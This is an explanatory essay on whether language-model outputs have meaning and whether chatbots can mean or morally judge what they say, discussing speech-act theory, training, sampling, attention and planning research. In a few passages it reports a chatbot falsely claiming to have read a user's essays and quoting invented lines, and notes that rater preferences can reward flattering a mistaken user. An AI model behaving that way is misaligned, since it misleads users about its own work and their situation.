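# Whether AI systems can mean what they say, and whether they can make moral judgments

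## The distinctions between sentence, speaker and judgment

A language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Companies train these models further to answer users, producing chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask chatbots about right and wrong, and the answers look like moral judgments. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about whether they are. Some argue that the words have no meaning at all, because they are produced without any intention to communicate.

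Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they read their partner's diary while the partner was away, and the chatbot replies, "It was wrong to read your partner's diary." This reply raises at least four questions.

1. Does the sentence have its ordinary English meaning?
2. Does the model mean it?
3. Is the model in the state of judging the act wrong?
4. Is the model a moral agent, a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does?

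Arguments about whether AI "understands" morality often conflate sentence meaning, speaker meaning and judgment. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that researchers use words like "understanding" in different senses and so risk talking past one another. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, separate sentence meaning from speaker meaning. They ask whether "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning when Claude outputs it, and set aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital.

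### How the answers come apart in people

Sentence meaning is what a sentence says in a public language on a particular occasion, whether or not its producer has that in mind. Speaker meaning is what the producer means by it. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green illustrates the difference with a neighbour who points out a wolfhound by saying "That deerhound is beautiful". The neighbour means the wolfhound, but "deerhound" still stands for a different breed. One person's mistake does not change what a word means in English, but a mistake made by enough people can. "Beg the question" now also means "raise the question" because so many people used it that way.

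The standard analysis of speaker meaning goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained it in 1957 in terms of the speaker's intentions, as Stone and Stojnić recount. Someone who uses the diary sentence to mean that the reading was wrong intends the listener to come to believe this by recognising that intention. Philosophers call this a communicative intention.

When an actor says the diary line on stage, the sentence has its usual meaning, but the actor is not telling anyone that they did wrong. We also can't infer from the performance what the actor thinks about reading diaries.

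A slip of the tongue can even make a sentence's meaning conflict with what the speaker meant. Suppose someone thinks the user had good reason to look and tries to say "It was right to read your partner's diary", but says "wrong" instead of "right". The sentence still means that the act was wrong, though the speaker neither meant nor believed that. Stone and Stojnić give a similar example, in which a speaker tries to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. In a trivia contest the speaker would lose the point, because "rats" still doesn't mean cats.

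Now take a hypocrite who tells a friend that it was wrong to read the diary and doesn't believe a word of it. The hypocrite does mean it, in Grice's sense: the friend is supposed to think the act wrong, and to think so because the hypocrite evidently wants to get that across. What is missing is the judgment. (Another sort of hypocrite believes that reading diaries is wrong and reads them anyway. Whether a person whom a moral opinion leaves wholly unmoved really holds that opinion is a dispute about the nature of moral judgment.)

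A parrot that has picked up the diary sentence from its owner means nothing by it and judges nothing, but it is harder to say whether the parrot produces an English sentence. In Green's example, a person who knows no Swahili, but knows that "Mbwa anabweka" consists of a noun and a verb, can utter the sentence, and it will still mean that the dog barks. Green contrasts this with dust that happens to settle in the shape of those letters, which contains no words because grammar played no part in how the shape came about. A parrot with one fixed string shows no sensitivity to grammar, so by Green's standard it seems to belong with the dust. Unlike the dust, however, the parrot copied the string from someone who was speaking English, and on some theories of meaning that history matters a lot.

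Moral agency belongs to the speaker and does not depend on any one sentence. The actor, the person who slipped and the hypocrite are all moral agents, which is why the hypocrite can be blamed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates moral agency from moral competence, the capacity to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations and to produce judgments that suit the context. A four-year-old may well think it wrong to take a sister's toy, but adults do not hold the child accountable as they would another adult. Moral agency and moral competence both differ from moral status, which concerns whether others can harm or wrong a being.

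### Uttering words, saying something and performing a speech act

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin (1911–1960) distinguished several things people do when they speak, and Green adapts his scheme into three levels. The first is uttering words, which Austin called a phatic act. It requires producing an expression in a way that is sensitive to its grammar, as the person with the Swahili sentence does. The second is saying something, a locutionary act, which also requires knowing what the sentence means. The third is performing a speech act proper, an illocutionary act, which also requires taking on a commitment, as people do when they assert, promise or warn.

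We report speech differently at each of these levels. "Mitch said, 'Mbwa anabweka'" is a fair report even if Mitch has no idea what the words mean. "Mitch said that the dog barks" implies that he understands his words, and "Mitch claimed that the dog barks" implies that he is also committed to their truth. Actors who understand their lines say that something is so without claiming it. Green argues that language models utter words, but takes no position on whether they do more than that.

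One sentence can be used for several speech acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. The diary sentence might be a reproach or a straightforward answer to a user who wanted to know. Either way, the speaker would normally be asserting something, which means putting a claim forward as true and becoming answerable for it.

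Insincerity does not prevent this. Austin classed insincere speech acts as "abuses", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), and an abuse is still a performance of the act. So the hypocrite has asserted that the reading was wrong. Austin also distinguished speech acts from their further effects, which he called perlocutionary. If the user feels ashamed and confesses to the partner, the reply has had such an effect, but a user might feel the same shame on reading the sentence in a novel. The effect on the user is therefore weak evidence of what the model was doing.

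Austin might not have liked the way Green separates these layers. Austin treated the locutionary act as an abstraction from the whole speech act, and he thought "true" and "false" apply most fundamentally to the illocutionary act. If so, it is less obvious that a reply could be true if nobody asserted it. Green's view, by contrast, allows a person to say something true without knowing what they are saying.

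### Semantics and metasemantics

Two kinds of theory address the meaning of "wrong" in the chatbot's reply. A semantic theory specifies what the words and sentences of a language mean, and a metasemantic theory explains what gives them those meanings. The philosopher David Lewis warned in 1970 that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares the two kinds of theory to the tasks of an anthropologist who studies table manners in a distant community. The anthropologist can describe which actions at the table count as rude there, and can also explain what about the community makes those its manners rather than others.

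Much of the argument over language models is metasemantic, meaning that it concerns what gives words their meaning. Two people can agree that the reply, if it means anything, means that it was wrong to read the diary. One may hold that it means this because English speakers use the words that way and training connects the model to their usage. The other may think that the model's own internal states would also need to have the right role. Comparing these answers requires knowing how a model produces a sentence.

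### How a language model produces the reply

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number called a weight. Engineers choose a task and a measure of error, rather than writing the rules by which the network turns input into output. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce the error.

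When a user sends a message, software cuts the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers. At first the vector for "diary" is the same in every conversation. It then passes through many layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the preceding tokens, weighted by their relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network link "it" to "the class". Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel and can specialise in different relationships between words.

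In this way the vectors come to reflect context, including the sense in which a text uses a word. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket", which occurs near "tennis" and "serve" in some texts and near "din" and "banging" in others. Training pushes the vectors for the two kinds of occurrence apart because that improves the predictions. Something similar presumably happens with "wrong" in "wrong number" and in "wrong to read a diary".

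From the vector at the last token, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

This is the probability of each candidate for the next position, given all the text so far. Suppose the reply has got as far as "It was", and that only three continuations have any chance: "wrong" at 0.6, "understandable" at 0.3 and "fine" at 0.1. (The numbers are invented.) A sampling rule now picks one. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, lists the usual rules:

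- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so here it always gives "wrong".
- Temperature scaling sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a random draw. It raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 lifts "wrong" to about 0.78, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.47.
- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "fine" drops out and "wrong" rises to about 0.67.
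- Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only "wrong" is left.

The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, one token at a time, until the reply is complete.

So the same confession can get "It was wrong" in one run and "It was understandable" in the next. Keshet argues that this variability is not choice, since randomness adds no authorship. That seems right, but the random draw is only the last step. The probabilities depend on everything the network has computed from the conversation, and if "wrong" has a probability of 0.99, the draw hardly matters. Researchers who study moral verdicts can look at the probabilities directly. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses unfinished sentences such as "Stealing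 medicine for a dying child is morally", where "justified" may be more probable than "wrong" or the reverse.

"Wrong" gets a high probability partly because of pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in text from websites, books and articles, often trillions of words in total. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than replying to anyone. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a base model given a quiz question may well continue with "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Given the diary confession, it might produce another paragraph of confession.

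Engineers turn a base model into a chatbot through further training. First they train it on examples of good replies. InstructGPT, an early chatbot, used roughly 13,000 examples by human writers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and recent models often use millions, some of them machine-made. Next, people rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that replies with high scores from the reward model become more probable.

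The diary verdict may depend a good deal on this stage of training. If the raters liked replies that named the fault plainly, training made "It was wrong" more likely. But Stone and Stojnić note that raters often prefer a reply that supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints the user, and in that case the same procedure favours telling the diary reader that anyone would have looked. Some training for mathematics and programming uses a program to check whether the answer is correct, but no such program exists for whether it is wrong to read someone's diary.

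Accounts of language models that stop at pretraining can go wrong. Keshet states that sampling plays no part in training, but in reinforcement learning the model generates whole replies by sampling, and its weights change according to how the replies score. Millière and Buckner describe a more general error, the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that because language models learn by predicting tokens, they do nothing else and so cannot reason. This inference ignores the later training and mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Rejecting it shows only that "it just predicts the next word" is too quick an answer to any of the four questions, not that a model means or judges anything.

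### The precondition argument

On one line of thought, moral judgment, moral reasoning and moral agency all require states with moral content, meaning states that represent acts as, for example, wrong, fair or cruel. Anyone who ascribes any of the three to a language model must therefore first show that the model has such states.

This is the precondition argument. Keshet makes a similar argument against holding language models responsible. Keshet argues that responsibility requires states that are about something for the agent itself, and that language models have none. The precondition argument concerns the content of the model's own states, so showing that the diary sentence has its ordinary English meaning would not answer it, since the actor's line also has its ordinary meaning.

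## The argument that a language model's outputs have no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a sentence such as the diary reply has no meaning at all. Their claim is about literal meaning, which here is the same as sentence meaning, and not only about what the model itself means. The argument has two premises:

1. A string of words has a literal meaning on an occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
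2. Language models do not have those attitudes.

It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning. Anyone who thinks the diary reply means something has to reject one of the premises.

### Why meaning might need intentions

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that what Sita has said depends on which of the two she intends to talk about. Their best evidence is a case in which she says this after mistaking a piece of sports equipment in the window for the animal. Everyone else can see what the object is, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. On that interpretation, her statement is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge it false, and only her intention to talk about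 the animal could make it false.

Sometimes a speaker's words get their meaning from someone else's intention. If Sita overhears the sentence and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her report is about whichever kind of bat the original speaker meant, even if she doesn't know which kind that was.

Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," most readers take Maya to be wearing her own glasses. If they are told that Sita can see far only with her red glasses on, they take Sita to be wearing her own. Given other background, either woman could be wearing the other's glasses. Whether someone counts as "tall" also depends on the comparison. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, whose average height is 102 to 109 cm (a figure that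 Hattiangadi and Schoubye credit to ChatGPT).

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a general argument, meant to cover unambiguous words. It answers a critic who accepts that intentions choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word but says that an unambiguous word means the same whatever produces it. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and there are infinitely many possible languages in which it would mean different things. It gets its meaning in English from the conventions of English speakers, which are arbitrary and vary from place to place. "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Every word belongs to some language, so on this argument every use of a word needs an intention to tie it to one set of conventions.

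They don't think a speaker can mean something by a word just by intending to. For example, Sita cannot use "boot" in Toronto to mean the trunk of a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her.

Stone and Stojnić reject this premise for people as well as for chatbots. They draw on psychologists' models of speech, in which a concept activates several entries in the speaker's mental dictionary and the speaker selects the most active one. Sometimes that is the wrong entry, and a person who intends to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat", using the word "bat" without intending to. On this account, the entry that the speaker selected determines which word was used. The account is also right about Sita, since she selected the entry for the animal. The two accounts disagree only about slips, where the selection account seems better.

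They also argue that rules of English, not intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. They use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The writer can only sensibly mean Thatcher, but readers take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, because in a parallel sentence an object pronoun refers to the object of the previous clause. This is good evidence about that construction, but it is less clear whether it applies to the red glasses example. Even if a rule determines who "she" is once we know how the two sentences connect, something still has to determine how they connect, and that could be an intention.

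Sita's intention may determine whether she is speaking British or Canadian English, but the general argument doesn't show that a sentence produced without an intention belongs to no language. The language of the surrounding conversation might determine the sentence's language instead. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject proposals of this sort. They argue that borrowing a meaning from a community itself requires an intention, and that a photocopy has meaning only because it preserves the meaning of the original.

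### Intentions that nobody has to think about

Fluent speakers rarely think about conventions, and small children have no concept of one. To avoid asking too much of them, Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish explicit attitudes, thoughts a person could put into words, from implicit ones, which lie in how a person's mind is organised. Sita's implicit beliefs about English consist in having a concept for each word she understands, including two for "bat". If her thought that the animal is stuck causes her to say the sentence, she thereby implicitly intends to communicate that thought.

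This makes the first premise more plausible and the second harder to defend. An implicit intention requires only that an internal state with the right content explains the words. Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they mean Grice's more demanding kind. They point out that a reward model scores texts, not the propositions they express. It might give higher scores to replies that open with "Yes", whichever answer comes next. They also doubt that picking high-scoring text involves committing to a course of action, as intending does. These are good reasons to doubt that a model aims to change a user's mind by getting the user to recognise that aim, but they bear much less on whether states with content cause its words.

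### Tokens, training and chance

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own case for the second premise begins with tokenisation. Text is split into tokens based on frequent strings, such as "ee" and "ea", rather than units of meaning, so the model never receives information about which pieces are meaningful. But human listeners don't receive it either. Stone and Stojnić note that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can be the same stretch of sound, which the hearer has to divide into words. Common words also often get a token to themselves. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) looked for ambiguous words that were single tokens and ended up with more than 150 usable pairs of unrelated meanings for each of three models.

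Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that nothing in the vectors marks them as encoding language, since the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. But nerve impulses from the ear and the eye are also much alike, and we don't conclude that they carry no information about sounds or sights. Whether signals carry information about something presumably depends on how they connect to other things.

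They argue that a model is only ever trained to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next one. They overlook reinforcement learning and commit the redescription fallacy. In their example, Sita is asked the way from Jackson Heights to New York University and remembers facts about the F train. They say a model has only stored sequences such as "Ja", "ck", "son". That claim needs evidence from inside the network, because it is about what the network stores.

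Their last point is that a model samples at random from tokens that need not express the same thing, so the same question can get incompatible answers. Sita may also choose among several wordings, but all of them give the same directions. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, though, and it would be odd if a network had intentions at zero and lost them at 0.8. Human word selection isn't a choice among synonyms either, as "tennis bat" shows. Inconsistent answers are better evidence that a model has no stable belief on a topic than that it never has any intention.

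### How attention changes the vector for "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. This is true only when the word enters the network, before attention brings in the context. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, explains that an older method, Word2vec, gave each word one fixed vector, which could not reflect the word's sense in a particular sentence.

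Compare "The cave hid a bat" with "She swung the bat". A single attention head works as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The network looks up a starting vector for each token. Suppose vectors have two numbers, the first for wildlife and the second for sport. "Bat" is (1, 1), "cave" is (2, 0) and "swung" is (0, 2).
2. The head computes three further vectors from each one, a query, a key and a value, using weights learned in training. To keep the sums short, suppose all three equal the starting vector, and ignore the other words.
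3. The head scores each token by multiplying the query for "bat" with that token's key, number by number, and adding up. "Cave" scores 1×2 + 1×0 = 2, and "bat" itself scores 1×1 + 1×1 = 2.
4. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Equal scores give weights of one half each.
5. It averages the values using those weights, which gives (1.5, 0.5), and the network adds the result to the starting vector. "Bat" is now (2.5, 1.5).

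In the other sentence the same steps give (1.5, 2.5). In general, for a query q, keys kⱼ, values vⱼ and a key length of d:

weightⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

new vector = old vector + Σⱼ weightⱼ vⱼ

Real vectors are far longer, and their numbers have no such neat labels.

Attention draws only on preceding tokens, so when a text opens with "A bat is stuck in the window", the model gives "bat" the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about this case. But a chatbot's reply comes after a user's message, which usually contains clues about which meaning is intended.

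Experiments confirm that models use such clues. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" in models of different sizes. They measured how well the distance between the two "lamb" vectors predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings in the smallest model and about 60% in the best, close to the 64% benchmark for agreement between people. They also found heads that link the ambiguous word to the clue. In a model with 410 million parameters (adjustable weights), some of these heads still worked for "friendly sort of lamb" and for clues that were verbs, as in "He swung the bat". Disabling the heads they had identified clearly hurt the smallest model but had only a tiny effect on the larger one, perhaps because other heads do the same job.

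Scott and colleagues tested whether the different vectors affect what comes next. They took the vector for a word like "bank" from a sentence about a river, put it into a sentence about money, and let the model continue. After swaps in the middle layers, 66% to 79% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% matched, which is less surprising because little processing remains at that point. They had kept only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed, and the candidate word "bat" failed their checks for all three models. The experiment therefore shows where in a model the distinction is made, but not how often models make it.

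The single-vector claim is therefore false after the first step whenever the earlier text separates the senses. A more general worry remains, because a program could sort the uses of a foreign word into two groups by the words around them without representing what either group is about. Grindrod assumes, without trying to prove it, that assigning these vectors amounts to interpreting the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the vectors are still open to infinitely many interpretations. They also deny that a state's role in inference could settle which interpretation is correct, because a meaningless electrical circuit can have the same structure. The dispute is now about what gives any internal state its content, rather than about tokenisation.

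### Planning ahead

If an implicit intention is a state that explains a speaker's words, research on planning is relevant to whether models have such intentions. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans when an internal state representing a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to write preceding text that fits it. They gave models the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to produce "an" before "accountant".

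To look for plans, the researchers broke the models' internal activity down into features, components that each tend to become active for one concept. In a model with 14 billion parameters, features for "accountant" were already active before the article "an". Switching off such planning features made "an" less likely where the models had been right, and amplifying them made it more likely where the models had been wrong. The smallest models always chose "a". In a Spanish version of the task, the features responded to the English word for the answer, which suggests that they are not tied to one string of letters.

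Rhyme requires planning further ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "starving rabbit". When researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it ended the line with "powerful habit" instead.

Results for other models are mixed. Hanna and Ameisen found that the models they studied often identified a rhyme early but seldom built the line around it, while *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models. Planning is hard to establish partly because researchers can sometimes predict a coming word from an internal state that has no influence on it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a state as an active plan only if replacing it changes the rhyme.

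These findings make it hard to argue that a model can aim only at the next token. But they don't show that a model has the kind of intention Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. A plan to write "accountant" may be only about a word, whereas Sita's intention involves a thought about a bat and a window. To have an intention like Sita's, a model would need a state that represents a whole claim and leads it to write a sentence expressing that claim.

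### Ersatz meaning and the diary reply

If chatbot outputs mean nothing, we need to explain why they seem meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling in the sand happens to trace the words "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita finds the trail and automatically reads it as being about the animal or the sports equipment, whichever comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though if pressed she will agree that it means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she attributes to the trail "ersatz meaning", and think that users attribute the same kind of meaning to chatbot outputs.

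They think users can still learn from these outputs. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly and gets the output "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". On their view, nothing makes "bat" refer to the animal here, but the sentence would be irrelevant and obviously false if it were about a baseball bat. The user does best to pick the reading most likely to add to their knowledge.

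This explains how users choose a reading, but not why the chosen reading is so often true. An ant's trail would be right about mammals only by luck, whereas a chatbot's answer is right because its training reflects what English speakers have written about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, since a thing can be a reliable sign without being a sentence. But the difference makes the ant a poor model of a chatbot, and it leaves room for the view that a chatbot's link to English speakers gives its outputs real meaning.

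The argument implies that "It was wrong to read your partner's diary" is neither true nor false when a chatbot outputs it. If another chatbot tells the same user that it was fine, the two chatbots do not contradict each other. Neither chatbot has given the user testimony, so the user could not believe that the act was wrong on the first chatbot's word. The user might still read the words, think about the partner's privacy and conclude that it was wrong.

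The reply also contains the kinds of ambiguity that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. A "partner" may be a spouse or a business associate, and in British English a "diary" may be a book of appointments. Any person who read the user's confession would know which senses were intended. In discussing "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye briefly set aside cases in which a model's output relies on the user's prompt. The diary reply is such a case. So is the answer about flying mammals, yet they say that "bat" has no determinate meaning there. If a user's words can supply the comparison for "tall", it is unclear why they could not also supply the sense of "diary".

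## How a model's words could get meaning from the public language

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute over chatbot meaning to three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot talk is meaningful.
- An utterance is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that meaning needs intentions and that chatbots lack them, so they deny that chatbot talk is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever denied the first claim in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), and in a later book they also deny the second. Stone and Stojnić reject only the first. Others weaken the first claim by saying that the intentions may belong to the people whose texts the model learned from, or may be so slight that a model could have them. On all these views except Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, the diary reply can have its ordinary English meaning.

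Stone and Stojnić want to keep the claim that chatbot talk is meaningful, because criticism of chatbots seems to depend on it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had never retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had not written. We want to call that answer false, and only something with a meaning can be false. Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* makes a similar point about a machine-written biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If "Peano" in the text refers to nobody, we cannot separate the biography's true statements about him from its false ones.

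Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the answer is false as any user would read it, which is enough for a complaint. So the need to criticise chatbots gives us a reason to hope their words have meaning, but we still need to explain where the meaning comes from.

### Borrowing a name

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether the words in a model's output refer to things in the world. They imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of Peano from a one-sentence article saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete in 1931. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His text makes a false claim about Peano, even though the only thing Luke believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel. If ants traced the same letters, as in Putnam's example, the letters would not be about anyone.

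Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the history of the name, rather than what Luke believes, determines whom he is writing about. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known account of such chains. This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the user's head. Externalism offers an answer to people who say that a model cannot refer to apples because it has only received strings of letters. Those strings have histories too, and the article that informed Luke could also be in a model's training text.

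They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber, which is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But Izzy presumably wants to get out and means to say so, so the case does not show whether a system without intentions could refer.

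Kripke thought that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so they are not talking about the emperor when they call the aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be minimal, since small children can use names without thinking about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have even this minimal intention, and whether a model belongs to our speech community at all.

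Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the intention can be minimal. In their view, a person has it if they have a concept of Peano, acquired from the article, that explains why they write "Peano". Someone who later named an aardvark "Peano" would need a second concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models have no such concepts, but this depends on their disputed claims about what happens inside a network.

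In an article that Green quotes and criticises, the philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention to keep a name's reference. In his view, the intention matters because it makes usage continuous, and a model's design does this too. He reasons that engineers build models to apply words as the training texts do, so the reference carries over.

Green objects to Koch's statement that models use words "in just the same way" as those texts. One of the texts may record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, which a model without perception cannot do. Models also seem to learn words differently from people, by representing how the words are distributed over a huge body of text. Both differences are real, but Koch's argument requires only that the words keep their reference. People who are blind from birth also learn "red" differently from sighted people,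 and we still take them to be talking about red.

Green also objects that Koch explains only names and words for kinds of things. Words like "every" and "not" do not name anything that a chain could lead back to. Green proposes instead that models perform Austin's phatic acts, because they produce words in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Words in a phatic act, according to Green, always have their usual meaning, so this proposal covers the whole vocabulary. However, two languages could share a grammar and give every word a different meaning, so sensitivity to grammar alone cannot make a string English. Green seems to need the history of the words as well.

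### The main cause of the information

Cappelen and Dever leave intentions out altogether. Under their principle, as quoted by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a system can denote an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. The information is like a file labelled "Peano". Much of the file may be false, but if most of it comes from Peano, the label stands for him.

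This works better for a model that has processed thousands of texts about Peano than for Luke, whose file contains only one item. The ultimate source of that item is arguably Gödel, who produced the proof.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a model has one vector for the name, either no single person is its dominant source or a famous boxer is. In the second case, the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. But attention changes the vector according to the preceding text, so one name need not correspond to one file. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more serious objection is that most effects do not represent their causes. A dent in a car door, for example, does not refer to the lamp post that made it. Cappelen and Dever would say that the dent is not information in a file, but then they need something more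 than causation to explain what makes a model's internal states information about Peano.

In the later book, *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that asserts, asks and commands, and has beliefs and desires. Their main evidence is that people make sense of chatbots by ascribing such states to them, and that this works so reliably that philosophers should be slow to reject it. Stone and Stojnić object that we know a good deal about how ChatGPT works, and that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system or exactly where Grice went wrong. This objection seems fair. The book's thesis would also settle much more than what ChatGPT's sentences mean, because it implies that ChatGPT itself means what it says about the diary.

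### Meaning passed on by copying

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a more modest view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, with no beliefs or intentions of its own. Its words have only derivative meaning, which they inherit from text that people wrote. Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, which copies it. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, though nobody intended to make the copy.

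The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through simpler programs.

One program copies single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, as on a photocopy. But Lederman and Mahowald judge that if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, the string as a whole means nothing. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces each name with a different one. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is clearly meaningful because this program reliably carries over the structure of the original.

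Carrying over grammar is not always enough. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical, but nobody can understand it. So Lederman and Mahowald also require that a model's output be intelligible because its training text was intelligible. As a rough test, they ask what the model would produce if its training text were different. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would very probably produce gibberish.

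Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the photocopy case but present a dilemma for extending it to models. An expression is intelligible in a language if someone can understand it according to that language's conventions. The dilemma concerns whether understanding requires the audience to interpret the expression as its producer does.

- If it does not, intelligibility is cheap, because any string can be understood according to some possible language. Even the ants' trail is intelligible in that sense, so the output has only ersatz meaning.
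- If it does, nobody can understand a model's output, because the model has no interpretation of its own for the audience to share.

In their own test, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and that the statistics of the text stayed the same. The model would learn the same weights and produce the same strings, so they conclude that it is not sensitive to intelligibility after all.

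The test would wrongly imply that photocopied text has no meaning. A photocopier would treat a page of English* exactly as it treats a page of English, yet the copy would still mean whatever the original meant in English*. A device can pass on meaning without detecting it. This also helps with the dilemma, because the many possible languages matter less once the history of the words ties them to English. The ants' trail has no such history. There is still a real disagreement about new sentences. No author meant "Barack Obama was born in 1564", so someone who thinks each sentence needs an author's intention will say that the name-swapping program has produced nothing meaningful. Most people would probably find that harder to accept than the idea that the sentence gets its meaning from its parts and structure.

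Lederman and Mahowald raise a different problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent a new name for them and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", a figure in the French Revolution who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, yet presumably no text in the training data used it for him, so the model had no such use to copy. They consider whether the reference could come from the people who trained the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer, but find none of these explanations satisfactory. For example, they think the name would still have referred to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt. They take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions of their own.

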